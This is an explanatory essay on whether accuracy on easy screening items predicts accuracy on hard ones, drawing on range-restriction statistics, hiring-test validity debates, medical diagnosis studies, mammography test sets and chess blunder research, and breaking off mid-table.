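It is more realistic to assume that hard items require both care and knowledge. Psychologists call a model compensatory if plenty of one ability can make up for a lack of another, and noncompensatory if it can't. If a rater reads 90% of hard items carefully enough, knows what is needed for 30% of them, and the two are independent, the rater solves 27% of the items. Guessing on the rest gives an accuracy of 63.5% on questions with two options. Perfect care would raise this only to 65%, while doubling the rater's knowledge would raise it to 77%.

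It may be hard to tell from raters' answers whether a compensatory or a noncompensatory model is right. Ackerman matched compensatory items with noncompensatory ones and found minimal differences, mostly at combinations of abilities that few people would have. A requester would learn more by asking what raters must do to solve a hard item, and whether great care could make up for a lack of specialist training.

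### Items that reverse the order of raters

If hard items require a second ability that is unrelated to the first, accuracy on easy items doesn't help predict accuracy on hard ones. It can even be misleading if some hard items have negative discrimination, which means that stronger raters are less likely to get them right. For example, in the item response formula with a discrimination of −1, a difficulty of 0 and no guessing, a rater of ability −1 has a 73% chance of a correct answer and a rater of ability 1 has a 27% chance.

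A wrong answer key can make the better rater score lower. If two raters would give the true answer to a question with two options 90% and 60% of the time, a key with the answers swapped gives them scores of 10% and 40%. Only the scoring is at fault, since the first rater still gives the true answer more often.

The order can also reverse when the answer key is right, because a little knowledge can mislead. Take the question of whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia. Someone who has heard of neither city guesses and is right half the time. Someone who knows only that Sydney is large and famous may choose it 80% of the time, and so be right only 20% of the time. Someone who has studied Australian politics will nearly always be right. A screening test would lower accuracy on this question if it favored the second person over the first, and raise it if it selected the third. Similarly,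 stronger chess players err more often than weaker ones in certain positions.

The psychologist Asher Koriat calls questions that most people get wrong in the same way "consensually wrong". He found that people tend to be more confident in the popular answer than in the correct one, so asking raters how sure they are would make matters worse on such questions. Strong raters can still be more accurate than weak ones on these questions. For example, strong raters might be right 40% of the time and weak ones 20%, both below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

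### Why agreement with other raters can mislead

A requester without gold for hard items might prefer raters who agree with their peers. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, explain why this often works for decisions with two options. If a rater is right with probability *p* and a peer is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

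*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

On items with two possible answers, a rater and a peer agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the peer has accuracy *q* and errs independently of two raters with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the raters' rates of agreement with the peer differ by (*p*₁ − *p*₂)(2*q* − 1). When *q* is above one half, the more accurate rater agrees with the peer more often.

Kurvers and colleagues tested this on four datasets where the right answers were known. The rank correlation between a person's average agreement with the others and their accuracy was 0.56 among 101 radiologists reading mammograms and 0.83 among 40 dermatologists judging skin lesions. It was 0.84 both for 90 people forecasting political and economic events and for 99 people judging which of two cities was larger. About 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to identify strong performers reliably. This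 is good evidence for the method, but average accuracy was well above chance in all four datasets.

The formula predicts that if peers are right on only 30% of two-way items, a rater who is right on 60% will agree with them on 46% of items, while one who is right on 20% will agree on 62%. Choosing the raters who agree most with their peers would then select the least accurate ones. If peers are right exactly half the time, every rater agrees with them equally often. Even if peers are right 55% of the time, a ten-point difference in raters' accuracy produces only a one-point difference in agreement, so agreement is a poor guide to who is better when the items are nearly impossible for most raters.

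According to the paper, average accuracy must be above 50% and must stay above 50% after removing any two people. The second part matters in small groups. Three raters with accuracies of 90%, 50% and 30% average about 57%, but the best rater agrees with the others 42% of the time, less often than the middle rater, who agrees with the others 50% of the time. The result can also fail when average accuracy is above 50% if errors are more closely related within some subgroups than within others, for example when several raters have learned the same mistaken rule.

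A method can do well on average across all items and still fail on the hard ones. Kurvers and colleagues divided their cases into "kind" ones, which most people got right, and "wicked" ones, which most people got wrong. People who agreed more with others tended to be more accurate on the kind cases but not on the wicked ones. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not find the people who solve the wicked cases. They suggest that a method by Prelec and colleagues, which favors answers that are more popular than people predict, may help with these cases.

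A requester can't use agreement between raters to check whether most of them are right. When items have two possible answers, two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of items, and so do two who are each right 20% of the time.

### Telling an artifact from a real difference

A note published with Bond's article describes a way to check whether extra factors come from difficulty alone. The analyst fits a Rasch model to the real answers and uses the estimated abilities and difficulties to simulate new answers. Since one ability generates the simulated answers, any extra factors in them must be artifacts. If a factor analysis of the real answers finds much the same factors, a second ability isn't needed to explain them, but if the second factor is much stronger than in the simulated answers, difficulty alone doesn't explain it. Guilford's conclusion would have been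 far more persuasive if his three factors had passed this test.

The size of the main factor is a poor guide to whether all the items depend on one ability. In the reading data, the largest factor accounted for about 79% of the variance across the 20 items, but the letter-naming and decoding items depended on separate abilities. A more useful check is whether one ability explains all the relationships between items. *Usefulness of the DETECT program for assessing the internal structure of dimensionality* states the technical requirement that answers to different items should be independent once we take that ability into account. If, among raters with equal estimated ability, those who pass one hard item are more likely than the rest to pass other hard items, the hard items must have something in common that the single ability leaves out.

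Liao and colleagues describe another warning sign. When they fitted a standard one-ability model to data simulated from two abilities, easy items separated low scorers, and hard items separated high scorers, better than the model predicted. A more flexible one-ability model fitted these data better than the standard one, so this pattern alone does not prove that there are two abilities. However, the two-ability model that had generated the data fitted best, even after a penalty for its greater complexity, so analysts should compare all three models.

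A requester could also vary content and difficulty separately. In a test of medical image raters, the requester could blur some ordinary images to make them harder and add other images that are equally hard because they show rare diseases. Suppose that, after correction for noise in each score, accuracy on clear, ordinary images predicts accuracy on the blurred images much better than it predicts accuracy on the rare diseases. The rare diseases then probably require knowledge that the easy images don't test. Without the blurred images, the requester couldn't tell whether the prediction had failed because of content or difficulty.

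All these checks need the same raters to answer many easy and many hard items, and the analyses of individual items also need many raters. The checks also need a trustworthy answer key for the hard items. If an analyst swapped the right and wrong answers in the key for every hard item with two answer choices, the raters would agree with one another as often as before, but the correlation between their accuracy on easy and hard items would change sign. Without a trustworthy key, or some other reason to believe that most raters are right, an analyst cannot tell from the answers alone whether the best raters on easy items are the best or the worst on hard ones.

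## Why does a screening test predict less after it has been used?

Even with a trustworthy answer key for the hard items, a researcher can normally study only the raters who passed the screening test, so nobody knows how accurate the rejected applicants would have been. Screening scores vary less among those who passed than among all applicants, so they can account for less of the variation in accuracy on hard items. This effect, called range restriction, lowers the correlation between screening scores and that accuracy, even though neither the test nor any rater has changed.

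### How far the correlation falls

Suppose that an organization admits raters by their test scores alone. Let *r* be the correlation between scores and accuracy on hard items among all applicants, and let *u* be the standard deviation of scores among those admitted, divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. The correlation among those admitted is then

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

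The statistician Karl Pearson worked out this relationship in 1903, but it is usually named after the psychologist Robert Thorndike, who presented it in a 1949 book on personnel selection. The relationship follows from splitting accuracy on hard items into a part that the score predicts and a part that it doesn't. Measured in standard deviations of that accuracy, the first part has a spread of *r* and the second has a spread of √(1 − *r*²). Admitting people by score shrinks the spread of the first part to *ru* and leaves the spread of the second unchanged. The new correlation is the spread of the first part divided by the new total spread.

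For example, suppose *r* is 0.5 and scores are normally distributed. If the organization keeps the top half of applicants, *u* is 0.60 and the correlation drops to 0.33. If it keeps the top fifth, *u* is 0.47 and the correlation drops to 0.26.

Researchers can run the formula backwards to estimate the correlation among applicants, as R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* sets out:

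*r* = (*r*′/*u*) / √(1 − *r*′² + *r*′²/*u*²).

With 0.33 and 0.60, this gives 0.50 again. But the correction magnifies sampling error. If the 0.33 came from 100 raters, its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.14 to 0.49, and the corrected interval from 0.23 to 0.69.

### A low correlation doesn't mean that the test failed

The benefit of screening is how much more accurate the admitted raters are than applicants as a whole. In the same example, the top half of applicants score an average of 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, and the top fifth score 1.40 above it. Multiplying by 0.5 gives their advantage on hard items, which is 0.40 and 0.70 standard deviations. If applicants average 65% on hard items with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the top half will average 67.4% and the top fifth 69.2%. Admitting only the top fifth therefore improves accuracy more, even though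 the correlation between test scores and hard-item accuracy is lower among those admitted.

*John C. Flanagan's Contributions Within and Beyond I-O Psychology* (Cucina and Bowling, 2016) describes a Second World War experiment in which the US Army Air Forces sent 1,143 men to pilot training regardless of their scores on the selection tests. Normally, it would have turned away 42% of them. Among the 1,036 men whose results the program's psychologists analyzed, the combined test score correlated at 0.64 with completing the training. Among the 136 of them who would have met the stricter standards in force at the end of the war, the correlation was only 0.18. For one coordination test, the correlation was 0.40 in the larger group and −0.03 in the smaller one.

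Someone who studied only the 136 qualified men might well have dropped the coordination test as useless. If the men had been selected this strictly on the combined score alone, Thorndike's formula would predict a correlation of about 0.34, not 0.18. The gap could be due to chance because the group was small, and the men also had to pass a separate qualifying examination.

### When the organization selects on something else

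Thorndike's formula fits direct selection, in which the test score alone decides who gets in. Le and Schmidt (2006) call it by far the most widely used correction, but selection is often indirect. An employer may have chosen people by an interview, a different test, or a total that included the test score. The formula can then give an estimate that is much too low or much too high.

To see how it can be too low, suppose an organization adds each applicant's gold score to a grade for a writing sample and admits the top half. Among applicants, the two measures are unrelated, and each correlates at 0.5 with accuracy on hard items. Among those admitted, the two measures correlate at −0.47, because anyone with a poor gold score needed a good writing sample to get in. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) reports the same effect in simulated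 university admissions with two unrelated criteria.

The correlation between gold scores and accuracy on hard items falls from 0.50 to 0.27 because the raters who got in with low gold scores are unusually strong on the other part of the total the organization used to select them. The spread of gold scores falls much less, to 83% of its original value, so the simple formula raises the correlation only from 0.27 to 0.32. Another formula in Thorndike's book, Case III, would recover the 0.50, but it requires those totals.

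The estimate can be too high when the organization infers *u* from the share of applicants it admitted. Suppose it admitted half of them using an interview whose results were unrelated to gold scores or accuracy on hard items. If it later gives these raters a gold test and finds a correlation of 0.33, that is already a fair estimate for all applicants. If the organization assumes that admitting half means *u* is 0.60, it will wrongly adjust the estimate to 0.50.

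Admissions data from 174 American colleges show how far off this assumption can be. The colleges made offers to 62% of applicants on average. If they had selected only on the SAT, a standardized admission test, *u* for SAT scores would have been about 0.65, but it was about 0.83.

### The dispute over hiring tests

Overcorrection may have inflated much of the evidence on how well hiring tests predict job performance. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarized that evidence in 1998, and employers and researchers relied on their figures for more than two decades. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined the corrections behind those figures in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*.

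To calculate *u*, a researcher needs the spread of scores among applicants. Normally, only predictive studies, which test applicants and measure their performance later, provide it. About 80% of the studies were concurrent, meaning that researchers tested current employees, whom the employer had usually hired on some other basis. Reviewers often applied the average correction from the predictive studies to all the studies.

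Sackett and colleagues calculated that this correction was usually far too large for concurrent studies, which test current employees. If a test correlates at 0.50 or less with what the employer actually used to choose people, and the employer hired more than a tenth of applicants, *u* will be roughly 0.90 or higher. One European review of ability tests had estimates of *u* for only 20 of its 120 studies, and they averaged about 0.62. Correcting with that figure, and for noise in performance ratings, raised the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62, although 78% of the studies were concurrent.

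The revised estimates for several common methods are much lower:

| Hiring method | Schmidt and Hunter's estimate (1998) | Revised estimate (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Work sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Range restriction explains only part of the change. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain that some estimates changed because newer data were available. They also cite an analysis of 113 studies from this century in which the figure for cognitive ability was only 0.23, even after correction. One explanation suggested there is that jobs now depend more on teamwork and less on manufacturing, which would be a real change in what the tests predict.

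In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (2023), Oh, Mendoza and Le objected that missing data on applicants don't show that no restriction occurred. They cite older reviews in which predictive and concurrent studies found similar correlations before any correction, and infer that both kinds of study suffered similar restriction. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because applicants and employees also differ in other ways, such as how hard they try on the test. Their stronger argument is that a test which makes up half of a two-part total will usually correlate with that total at 0.71 or more, so even indirect selection can reduce the spread of scores considerably. They would estimate the spread among applicants from national data on job applicants, adjusted downward because applicants for any one job differ less.

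Sackett's team replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they favor correction when the necessary information exists. They were concerned about reviews that combine many studies, most of which don't record how the employees were hired.

Other critics disagree about the lower figures for mental ability. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, argue that they lead to several paradoxes. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomes them but considers it dubious to use corrected correlations for selection at all. *Predictive validities* (2009) had already made a similar complaint about the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions. Correction raised the test's correlations with later results from 0.24 to 0.38 in one case and from 0.25 to 0.50 in another. The paper argued that a test which predicts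 poorly among the students studied will probably predict poorly among applicants too, but the pilot experiment is a clear counterexample. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) again defends the use of the tests in hiring and admissions.

Sackett's team seems right that one correction should not apply to every study. Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51 for cognitive ability depends on a *u* of 0.67, but 264 later, comparable studies of the same set of tests gave a *u* of 0.94. Still, as Sackett's team acknowledges, leaving a study uncorrected gives a lower bound whenever there was some restriction. Calculating how far that bound is from the true value requires scores that most of the original researchers never collected.

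### Pass marks near the ceiling

The same problem occurs in rater pools, and easy gold questions make it worse. When most applicants get nearly everything right, those who meet a strict pass mark can have only one or two different scores, and the difference between those scores is mostly luck.

We can calculate the effect for a pool with equal numbers of raters like Dan, Eva and Finn. Their accuracy is 88%, 95% and 98% on easy items, and 12%, 27% and 50% on hard items that nobody can guess. Each rater takes a test of 20 easy questions. The correlations in the table are between test scores and true accuracy on hard items, so they contain no noise from a hard test.

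| Pass mark | Share of applicants admitted | Correlation among those admitted | Their average accuracy on hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.59 | 30% |
| 17 of 20 | 93% | 0.56 | 31% |
| 19 of 20 | 67% | 0.33 | 36% |
| 20 of 20 | 38% | Impossible to calculate | 40% |

With no pass mark, the scores have a reliability of 0.39, as calculated earlier. Among raters who score 19 or 20, the reliability is only 0.11. This drop matters if the organization wants to use the scores again, such as to assign the hardest items to its best raters. A requester who demands a perfect score gets the most accurate group in the table but can't use the scores to rank the raters in it, because they all have the same score.

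### What an organization needs to record

An organization that wants to know whether its test works should keep the scores of everyone who took it, including those who failed. If it admits raters by that score alone, it can calculate *u* from these records. Gross and Fleischman write in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* that the formula is then correct if accuracy rises in a straight line with the score and varies by the same amount around that line at every score.

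Easy gold tests are unlikely to meet the straight-line condition. Between Dan and Eva, each extra point of accuracy on easy items goes with about two points on hard ones, but between Eva and Finn it goes with about eight. With a pass mark of 19, the formula raises the correlation from 0.33 to 0.70, but the true figure for all applicants is 0.59. The organization can't detect this error from the raters it admitted, because part of the bend lies below the pass mark.

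It should also record anything else that influenced admission, and why it later removed any rater. Raters still working at the end of an Appen job, for example, have passed the initial quiz and also scored well enough on the gold questions mixed into the work. Anyone studying the test would also need a copy of the judgments that Appen discards when it removes a worker, since they are the best evidence of how low scorers do on real work.

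The most informative data come from applicants whom the organization admits at random, regardless of their scores, even if it never uses their labels. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 applicants fail and the organization admits 50 of them at random. Counting each of the 50 as ten people in the analysis restores the original mix of applicants without assuming a linear relationship. If each of them answers 100 hard questions with known answers, the standard error of their average accuracy will be about one percentage point. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, applicants below the median would be 4.8 points less accurate on hard items than those above it, so 50 people would be enough to detect the difference.

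## Does a clinician's accuracy on routine cases predict accuracy on difficult ones?

In medicine, where many difficult cases eventually get a definite answer, the first results on this question were discouraging. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) describes how researchers at Michigan State University and McMaster University in the early 1970s observed experienced doctors and students examining standardized patients, who act out an illness. The researchers hoped to find a general skill of diagnosis, but both groups worked in much the same way, forming a few hypotheses within minutes and then gathering information to test them. Experts differed mainly in having better hypotheses.

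Success on one problem was a poor predictor of success on another, with typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3. Arthur Elstein and his colleagues called this content specificity, and researchers now usually call it case specificity.

Correlations this low are easy to misread. If scores on any two single cases correlate at *r*, then scores on two sets of *n* cases each will correlate at

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

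If the correlation between single cases (*r*) is 0.2, scores on two sets of ten cases would correlate at 0.71. If *r* is 0.1, they would still correlate at 0.53. Elstein's finding therefore shows that a single case is a very poor test, but it doesn't rule out a general ability that a longer test could measure.

### How many cases a test needs

Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006), in *How specific is case specificity?*, looked for the source of the inconsistency in scores from three Medical Council of Canada examinations, taken by a total of 6,342 graduating medical students. Each examination had about 35 written cases, followed by questions about key steps in gathering data, diagnosis or treatment. The researchers divided the variation in scores among possible sources, such as differences between students and differences between cases.

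Overall differences between students were the smallest source of variance. Students' unexpected successes and failures had an average variance of 0.1106 for particular questions and 0.0195 for particular cases. About 80% of the error variance came from questions within the same case. For example, a student might identify a disease correctly and then choose the wrong treatment. The name "case specificity" is therefore slightly misleading, since most of the inconsistency occurs within cases. Some of the inconsistency is also luck. Each student answered each question only once, so the analysis can't separate a gap in knowledge from a slip.

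The reliability of the examinations ranged from 0.54 with one question per case to 0.58 with two or three. If we take 0.56 as the reliability of a 35-case test, we can estimate the reliability of shorter and longer tests of the same kind. For the last column, we assume that accuracy on all cases depends on a single ability and that we can measure accuracy on the difficult ones without error.

| Cases in the test | Reliability | Highest expected correlation with accuracy on difficult cases |
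|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 35 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 110 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

A screening test with ten cases would therefore be a weak predictor even under ideal conditions. But graduating students are unusually uniform, and a test would be more reliable among applicants who differed more. A licensing examination used to predict doctors' later diagnostic errors would have the same limit on reliability. Range restriction would also weaken the prediction, because people who fail the examination don't practise.

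The examinations do provide some evidence of a general ability, since more than half the variance in total scores reflected stable differences between students. Students' final marks in ten clinical disciplines also support this. Correlations between disciplines were low to moderate, as case specificity would suggest, but researchers who used factor analysis on the marks found that students needed a general ability as well as specific knowledge. They concluded that case specificity also depends on how experienced the students are and how difficult the cases are. The general ability may not be skill at diagnosis, because diligence or good examination technique could also raise marks in every discipline.

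### When almost everyone gets the difficult cases wrong

An online experiment with 118 American general internists compared easy cases with hard ones, which the Canadian examinations and the final marks do not. Each internist diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two more difficult, as information arrived in stages. They were right 55.3% of the time on the easier cases and 5.8% on the difficult ones. Their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 on a scale of 0 to 10.

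This is strong evidence that accuracy can fall sharply on hard cases. Neither the internists' moderate success on the easier pair nor their confidence indicated that it would. But the experiment can show very little about whether the internists ranked in the same order on easy and difficult cases. If each internist gave one scored answer per case, 5.8% would be about 14 correct answers out of 236, and at least 100 of the internists would have got both difficult cases wrong. No analysis could rank those internists against each other on the difficult cases. The pass rates also limit the correlation, as Ferguson showed. An item that 55.3% of people pass and an item that 5.8% pass can correlate at no more than 0.22.

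*Diagnostic Performance of GPT-4o Compared to Radiology Residents* tested six residents and an AI model on 45 emergency cases. The odds of a correct diagnosis were about 98% lower on difficult cases than on easy ones. The differences between participants were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few cases at each level of difficulty.

### Specialists and students

Another approach is to compare people with different amounts of training. In *Expertise Related Changes in Resting‐State Functional Connectivity Patterns* (Cortese, Hruska and colleagues, 2026), ten gastroenterologists and ten second-year medical students each diagnosed 16 cases, choosing from four possible answers. The information about the patient agreed with the test data in the eight easy cases and conflicted with them in the eight hard ones.

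The gastroenterologists got 77% right overall and the students 62%. Both groups together averaged 77% on easy cases and 61% on hard ones. The specialists' advantage did not differ significantly between easy and hard cases, although the abstract describes it as greatest on easy cases.

With only ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a large interaction. The reported statistics imply a standard error of about 11 percentage points for the difference between the specialists' advantage on easy cases and their advantage on hard ones, so the two could have differed by 20 points without the difference being statistically significant.

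Norman's review has clearer evidence that specialists keep an advantage on hard cases. Expert nephrologists were much more successful than novices on very difficult kidney cases and relied far more on basic science. Experts make little use of basic science on ordinary cases, probably because they already know the solutions from experience. This helps explain why routine cases are a poor test of the skills needed for difficult ones, even though specialists can do well on both. Two doctors may recognize common diseases equally quickly but differ greatly in how well they can reason from physiology when the pattern is unfamiliar.

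A difference between groups is also weak evidence of how individuals rank. Suppose specialists average 15 points more than students on both easy and hard cases. Within each group, scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a person's easy score is unrelated to their hard score. In a pool with equal numbers of specialists and students, the two scores will correlate at 0.36. An easy test would help an organization hiring from the whole pool, but asking applicants whether they were specialists would help just as much. If the organization hired only specialists, the easy test would not help it predict which of them would do better on hard cases.

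Years of practice may predict accuracy even less well than specialist training does. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* compares clinicians' diagnoses of facial skin lesions in three settings. With a broad mix of possible diagnoses, clinicians with one to four years' experience were right 49.9% of the time, and those with more than eight years were right 49.1% of the time. When they only had to distinguish melanoma from benign lesions, the figures were 71.5% and 71.1%. Having fewer possible answers made the task much easier, but the more experienced group had no advantage in either of these settings.

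### Comparing the same people on easy and difficult cases

Studies that sort cases by difficulty usually compare group averages and don't correlate individuals' scores on easy and difficult cases. For example, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 radiologists each diagnose 20 cases to find out which kind of AI-generated explanation helped most. They used differences in case difficulty to check whether that result was robust.

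Sometimes we can estimate the missing correlation from the published averages. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023), 116 interns chose among five possible diagnoses for each chest X-ray. The researchers called an X-ray easy if all three of their experts diagnosed it correctly, and difficult if only two did. The final test had eight easy X-rays and two difficult ones. The interns averaged 65% accuracy on the easy ones and 40% on the difficult ones.

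Staal and colleagues report the standard deviation of each score (24 and 37 percentage points) and the result of a test comparing each intern's two scores. These figures imply that the difference between an intern's two scores had a standard deviation of about 37 points, compared with about 44 if the scores had been unrelated. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 between accuracy on easy and difficult X-rays. Because the published figures are rounded, the correlation could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.42, and the 95% confidence interval for a sample of this size is about 0.17 to 0.50.

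This is modest evidence that clinicians who are more accurate on easy X-rays also tend to be more accurate on difficult ones. The underlying relationship may be much stronger, because two difficult X-rays give a very noisy measure of ability. If the X-rays within each group were equally hard, the spread of scores suggests reliabilities of roughly 0.58 for the easy score and 0.25 for the difficult one. Correcting for noise in both would then raise the correlation to about 0.9. With only two difficult X-rays, though, that estimate could easily be far off.

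There are also reasons to expect a weaker relationship elsewhere. Two of the three groups of interns had just received feedback on 20 other X-rays, which improved their overall accuracy and may have produced part of the correlation. The difficult X-rays also had the same five possible answers as the easy ones. The result therefore applies best to harder examples of a familiar problem and applies less to cases that require knowledge of a disease the easy cases never included.

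The interns' confidence was more consistent than their accuracy. The same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.66 between their confidence on easy and difficult X-rays. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* reports correlations of 0.48 to 0.73 between confidence ratings on individual cases, well above the 0.1 to 0.3 that Elstein found for success. Part of this gap arises because a ten-point rating carries more information than a right-or-wrong score. Still, a clinician who sounds confident on easy cases will probably sound confident on difficult ones too, whether or not the diagnoses are right.

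An easy test can completely fail to distinguish between clinicians even when their accuracy on harder cases differs widely. In *Explainable transfer learning ensemble AI model for lung ultrasound pneumothorax detection*, 11 clinicians looked for collapsed lungs in 48 ultrasound cases, and their individual accuracies ranged from 64.6% to 93.8%. All 11 diagnosed 18 of the cases correctly, so a screening test made from those cases would have given every clinician a perfect score. On the other 30 cases, the weakest clinician was right about 43% of the time and the strongest 90%.

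Some of these differences reflected caution rather than skill. One clinician found every collapsed lung but correctly cleared only 54% of the normal cases. Another cleared every normal case but missed four collapsed lungs. As in Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter's model, which of the two ranked higher would depend on the mix of positive and negative cases.

### Mammography tests and screening practice

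In breast screening, researchers can compare readers' test scores with years of their real work. Britain's PERFORMS program regularly gives readers of mammograms (breast X-rays) sets of 60 challenging cases with known answers. Typically, about 35% of the cases show cancer. In ordinary screening, readers detect cancer in fewer than 1% of women, and most images are normal. The test is therefore harder than much of the work, whereas a test that screens raters with easy items is easier than the work. Because a correlation is the same in either direction, these comparisons still give evidence of how well readers' rankings carry over between cases of different difficulty.

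People may also behave differently when they know that no patient depends on the answer. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Screening Mammography* by having ten expert readers each re-read 200 examinations they had previously reported. Agreement between the original reports and the new readings, measured by Kendall's W, was between 0.69 and 0.73. For two readings, W is 0.5 when they are unrelated, so these figures correspond to rank correlations of only about 0.38 to 0.46. When five other experts read one set twice under identical conditions, W was 0.77, which corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.54. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from readers' own inconsistency, with the artificial setting adding a little.

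The readers did somewhat better on the test than in their original reports. This might not be an effect of testing, because Soh and colleagues had aimed to include equal numbers of cancers that each reader had missed and found, and someone re-reading so many past mistakes will probably correct some of them.

*Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti and colleagues, 2017) describes two studies that compared readers' test results with their performance in practice. In one, Rutter and Taplin gave 27 American radiologists a test of 113 examinations, 30 of them with cancer. Specificity (the share of normal cases that a reader clears) correlated at 0.41 between the test and practice, with a 95% credible interval from 0.16 to 0.62. The study found no evidence of a correlation for sensitivity (the share of cancers that a reader catches), but the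 interval ran from −0.27 to 0.59, so it could not rule out a fairly strong one.

*Certain performance values arising from mammographic test set readings correlate well* (2015) compares 20 radiologists' results on 60 test cases with two years of their practice records. Miglioretti and colleagues report that its significant correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.57. With only 20 people, even an observed correlation of 0.57 is compatible with a true value between about 0.17 and 0.81. According to HealthDay's *Test set performance indicators correlate well with clinical audit* (2015), the researchers advised caution in generalizing test-set specificity to the clinic. In Rutter and Taplin's study, however, specificity was the measure that carried over. Miglioretti and colleagues suggest that results differ between studies because the samples were small and the test sets, measures and statistical methods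 varied.

English data come from much larger samples. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual’s PERFORMS data?*, divided 447 readers into four groups by how many cancers they found in practice and how many women they recalled for further tests. They compared the groups' test results using the area under the curve, which measures how well readers separate cancers from other cases, regardless of their threshold for recall. Readers who found few cancers and recalled many women had lower scores than both groups that found many cancers. But group membership accounted for only about 4% of the variation in test scores.

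Across 452 English readers, the correlations between test and practice were also small, at 0.18 for the rate of cancer detection, 0.15 for the rate of recall, and 0.26 for the share of recalled women who had cancer. These figures understate the real relationship, because cancer is so rare that luck strongly affects even three years of results. A reader who met the study's minimum of 4,500 first readings would find about 35 cancers. At that volume, chance alone would give detection rates a standard deviation of about 1.3 per 1,000 women, compared with the observed 1.55. If every reader had done only the minimum, correcting for this noise would raise the correlation for cancer detection from 0.18 to about 0.34. Many probably read more, so the correction should be smaller.

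The test was more useful for finding weak readers than for ranking everyone. In clinical practice, the 56 readers with exceptionally low scores on at least one test set found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, while the others found 7.9. The low scorers recalled 5.5% of women and the others 5.3%, so reluctance to recall doesn't by itself explain why the low scorers found fewer cancers. They were probably less skilled at telling which women needed further tests.

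A high sensitivity score is harder to interpret. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared 41 Australian readers' test results with the change in their cancer detection rates from the two years before the test to the two years after. Sensitivity on the test correlated with improvement in detection rates at 0.69, but specificity correlated at −0.53 and the area under the curve at only 0.07. The readers who improved most tended to catch more cancers on the test but also to raise more false alarms, and they were hardly better at telling cancers from other cases. An organization that scored applicants only on the cancers they caught could mistake a greater willingness to recall for skill.

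## Do stronger chess players stay stronger in difficult positions?

In mammography studies, each reader sees few cancers, so chance makes the results less precise. Chess researchers have records of millions of decisions, a good measure of each player's strength and, for some positions, answers that are certain no matter how hard they are for people to find. *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology* (Vaci and Bilalić, 2016) cites the game's clear rules and precise ratings as reasons psychologists use it to study thinking and skill.

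### Ratings and solved positions

Chess players have an Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, which rises and falls with their results. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, that player's expected score, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A rating lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91. Players who score higher than expected gain points, and those who score lower lose them. Most amateurs have ratings between 1000 and 2000, while the world's best are above about 2500.

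The Elo model is the Rasch model with an opponent in place of an item, and one unit of Rasch ability equals about 174 Elo points. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) presents an AI model that imitates players of different strengths. The paper describes the one-dimensional rating scale as "quite robust in practice", but acknowledges that players with the same rating may differ in ways the scale misses.

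Endgame tablebases provide the certain answers. To build one, programmers start from finished positions, such as checkmates, and work backwards until they know the result of every position with a given number of pieces, assuming perfect play by both sides. Tablebases with six pieces, including the two kings, were complete by 2005. Chess engines, the programs that now beat every human, can evaluate any position, but their evaluations are usually estimates when there are more pieces on the board.

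*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) uses positions with at most six pieces from about 200 million games on an online server for amateurs and about a million games from international tournaments between the strongest players. It counts a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. It excludes positions that were already lost, since no move could make them worse, which leaves 24.6 million decisions from the online games and 880,000 from the tournaments.

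### How errors rise with difficulty

Anderson and colleagues measured a position's difficulty by the share of legal moves that are blunders. If a player has 20 legal moves and 18 are blunders, the difficulty is 0.9, which is also the chance that a random move is a blunder. The measure is crude, because the only safe move may be an obvious one, such as recapturing a piece. Even so, the share of players who blundered rose very steadily as this measure increased.

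Higher-rated players also blundered less, by nearly the same proportion at every level of difficulty. If a rating gain halved blunders in safe positions, it would roughly halve them in dangerous ones too. On average, then, stronger players stayed stronger in difficult positions.

To describe the rise in errors, the researchers supposed that each safe move is *c* times as likely to be chosen as each blunder. If *d* is the difficulty, the error rate is then

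*d* / (*c* − (*c* − 1)*d*).

The best fit was a *c* of about 15 for the online games and about 100 for the tournaments, which gives these error rates:

| Difficulty | Online players | Tournament players | Gap in percentage points |
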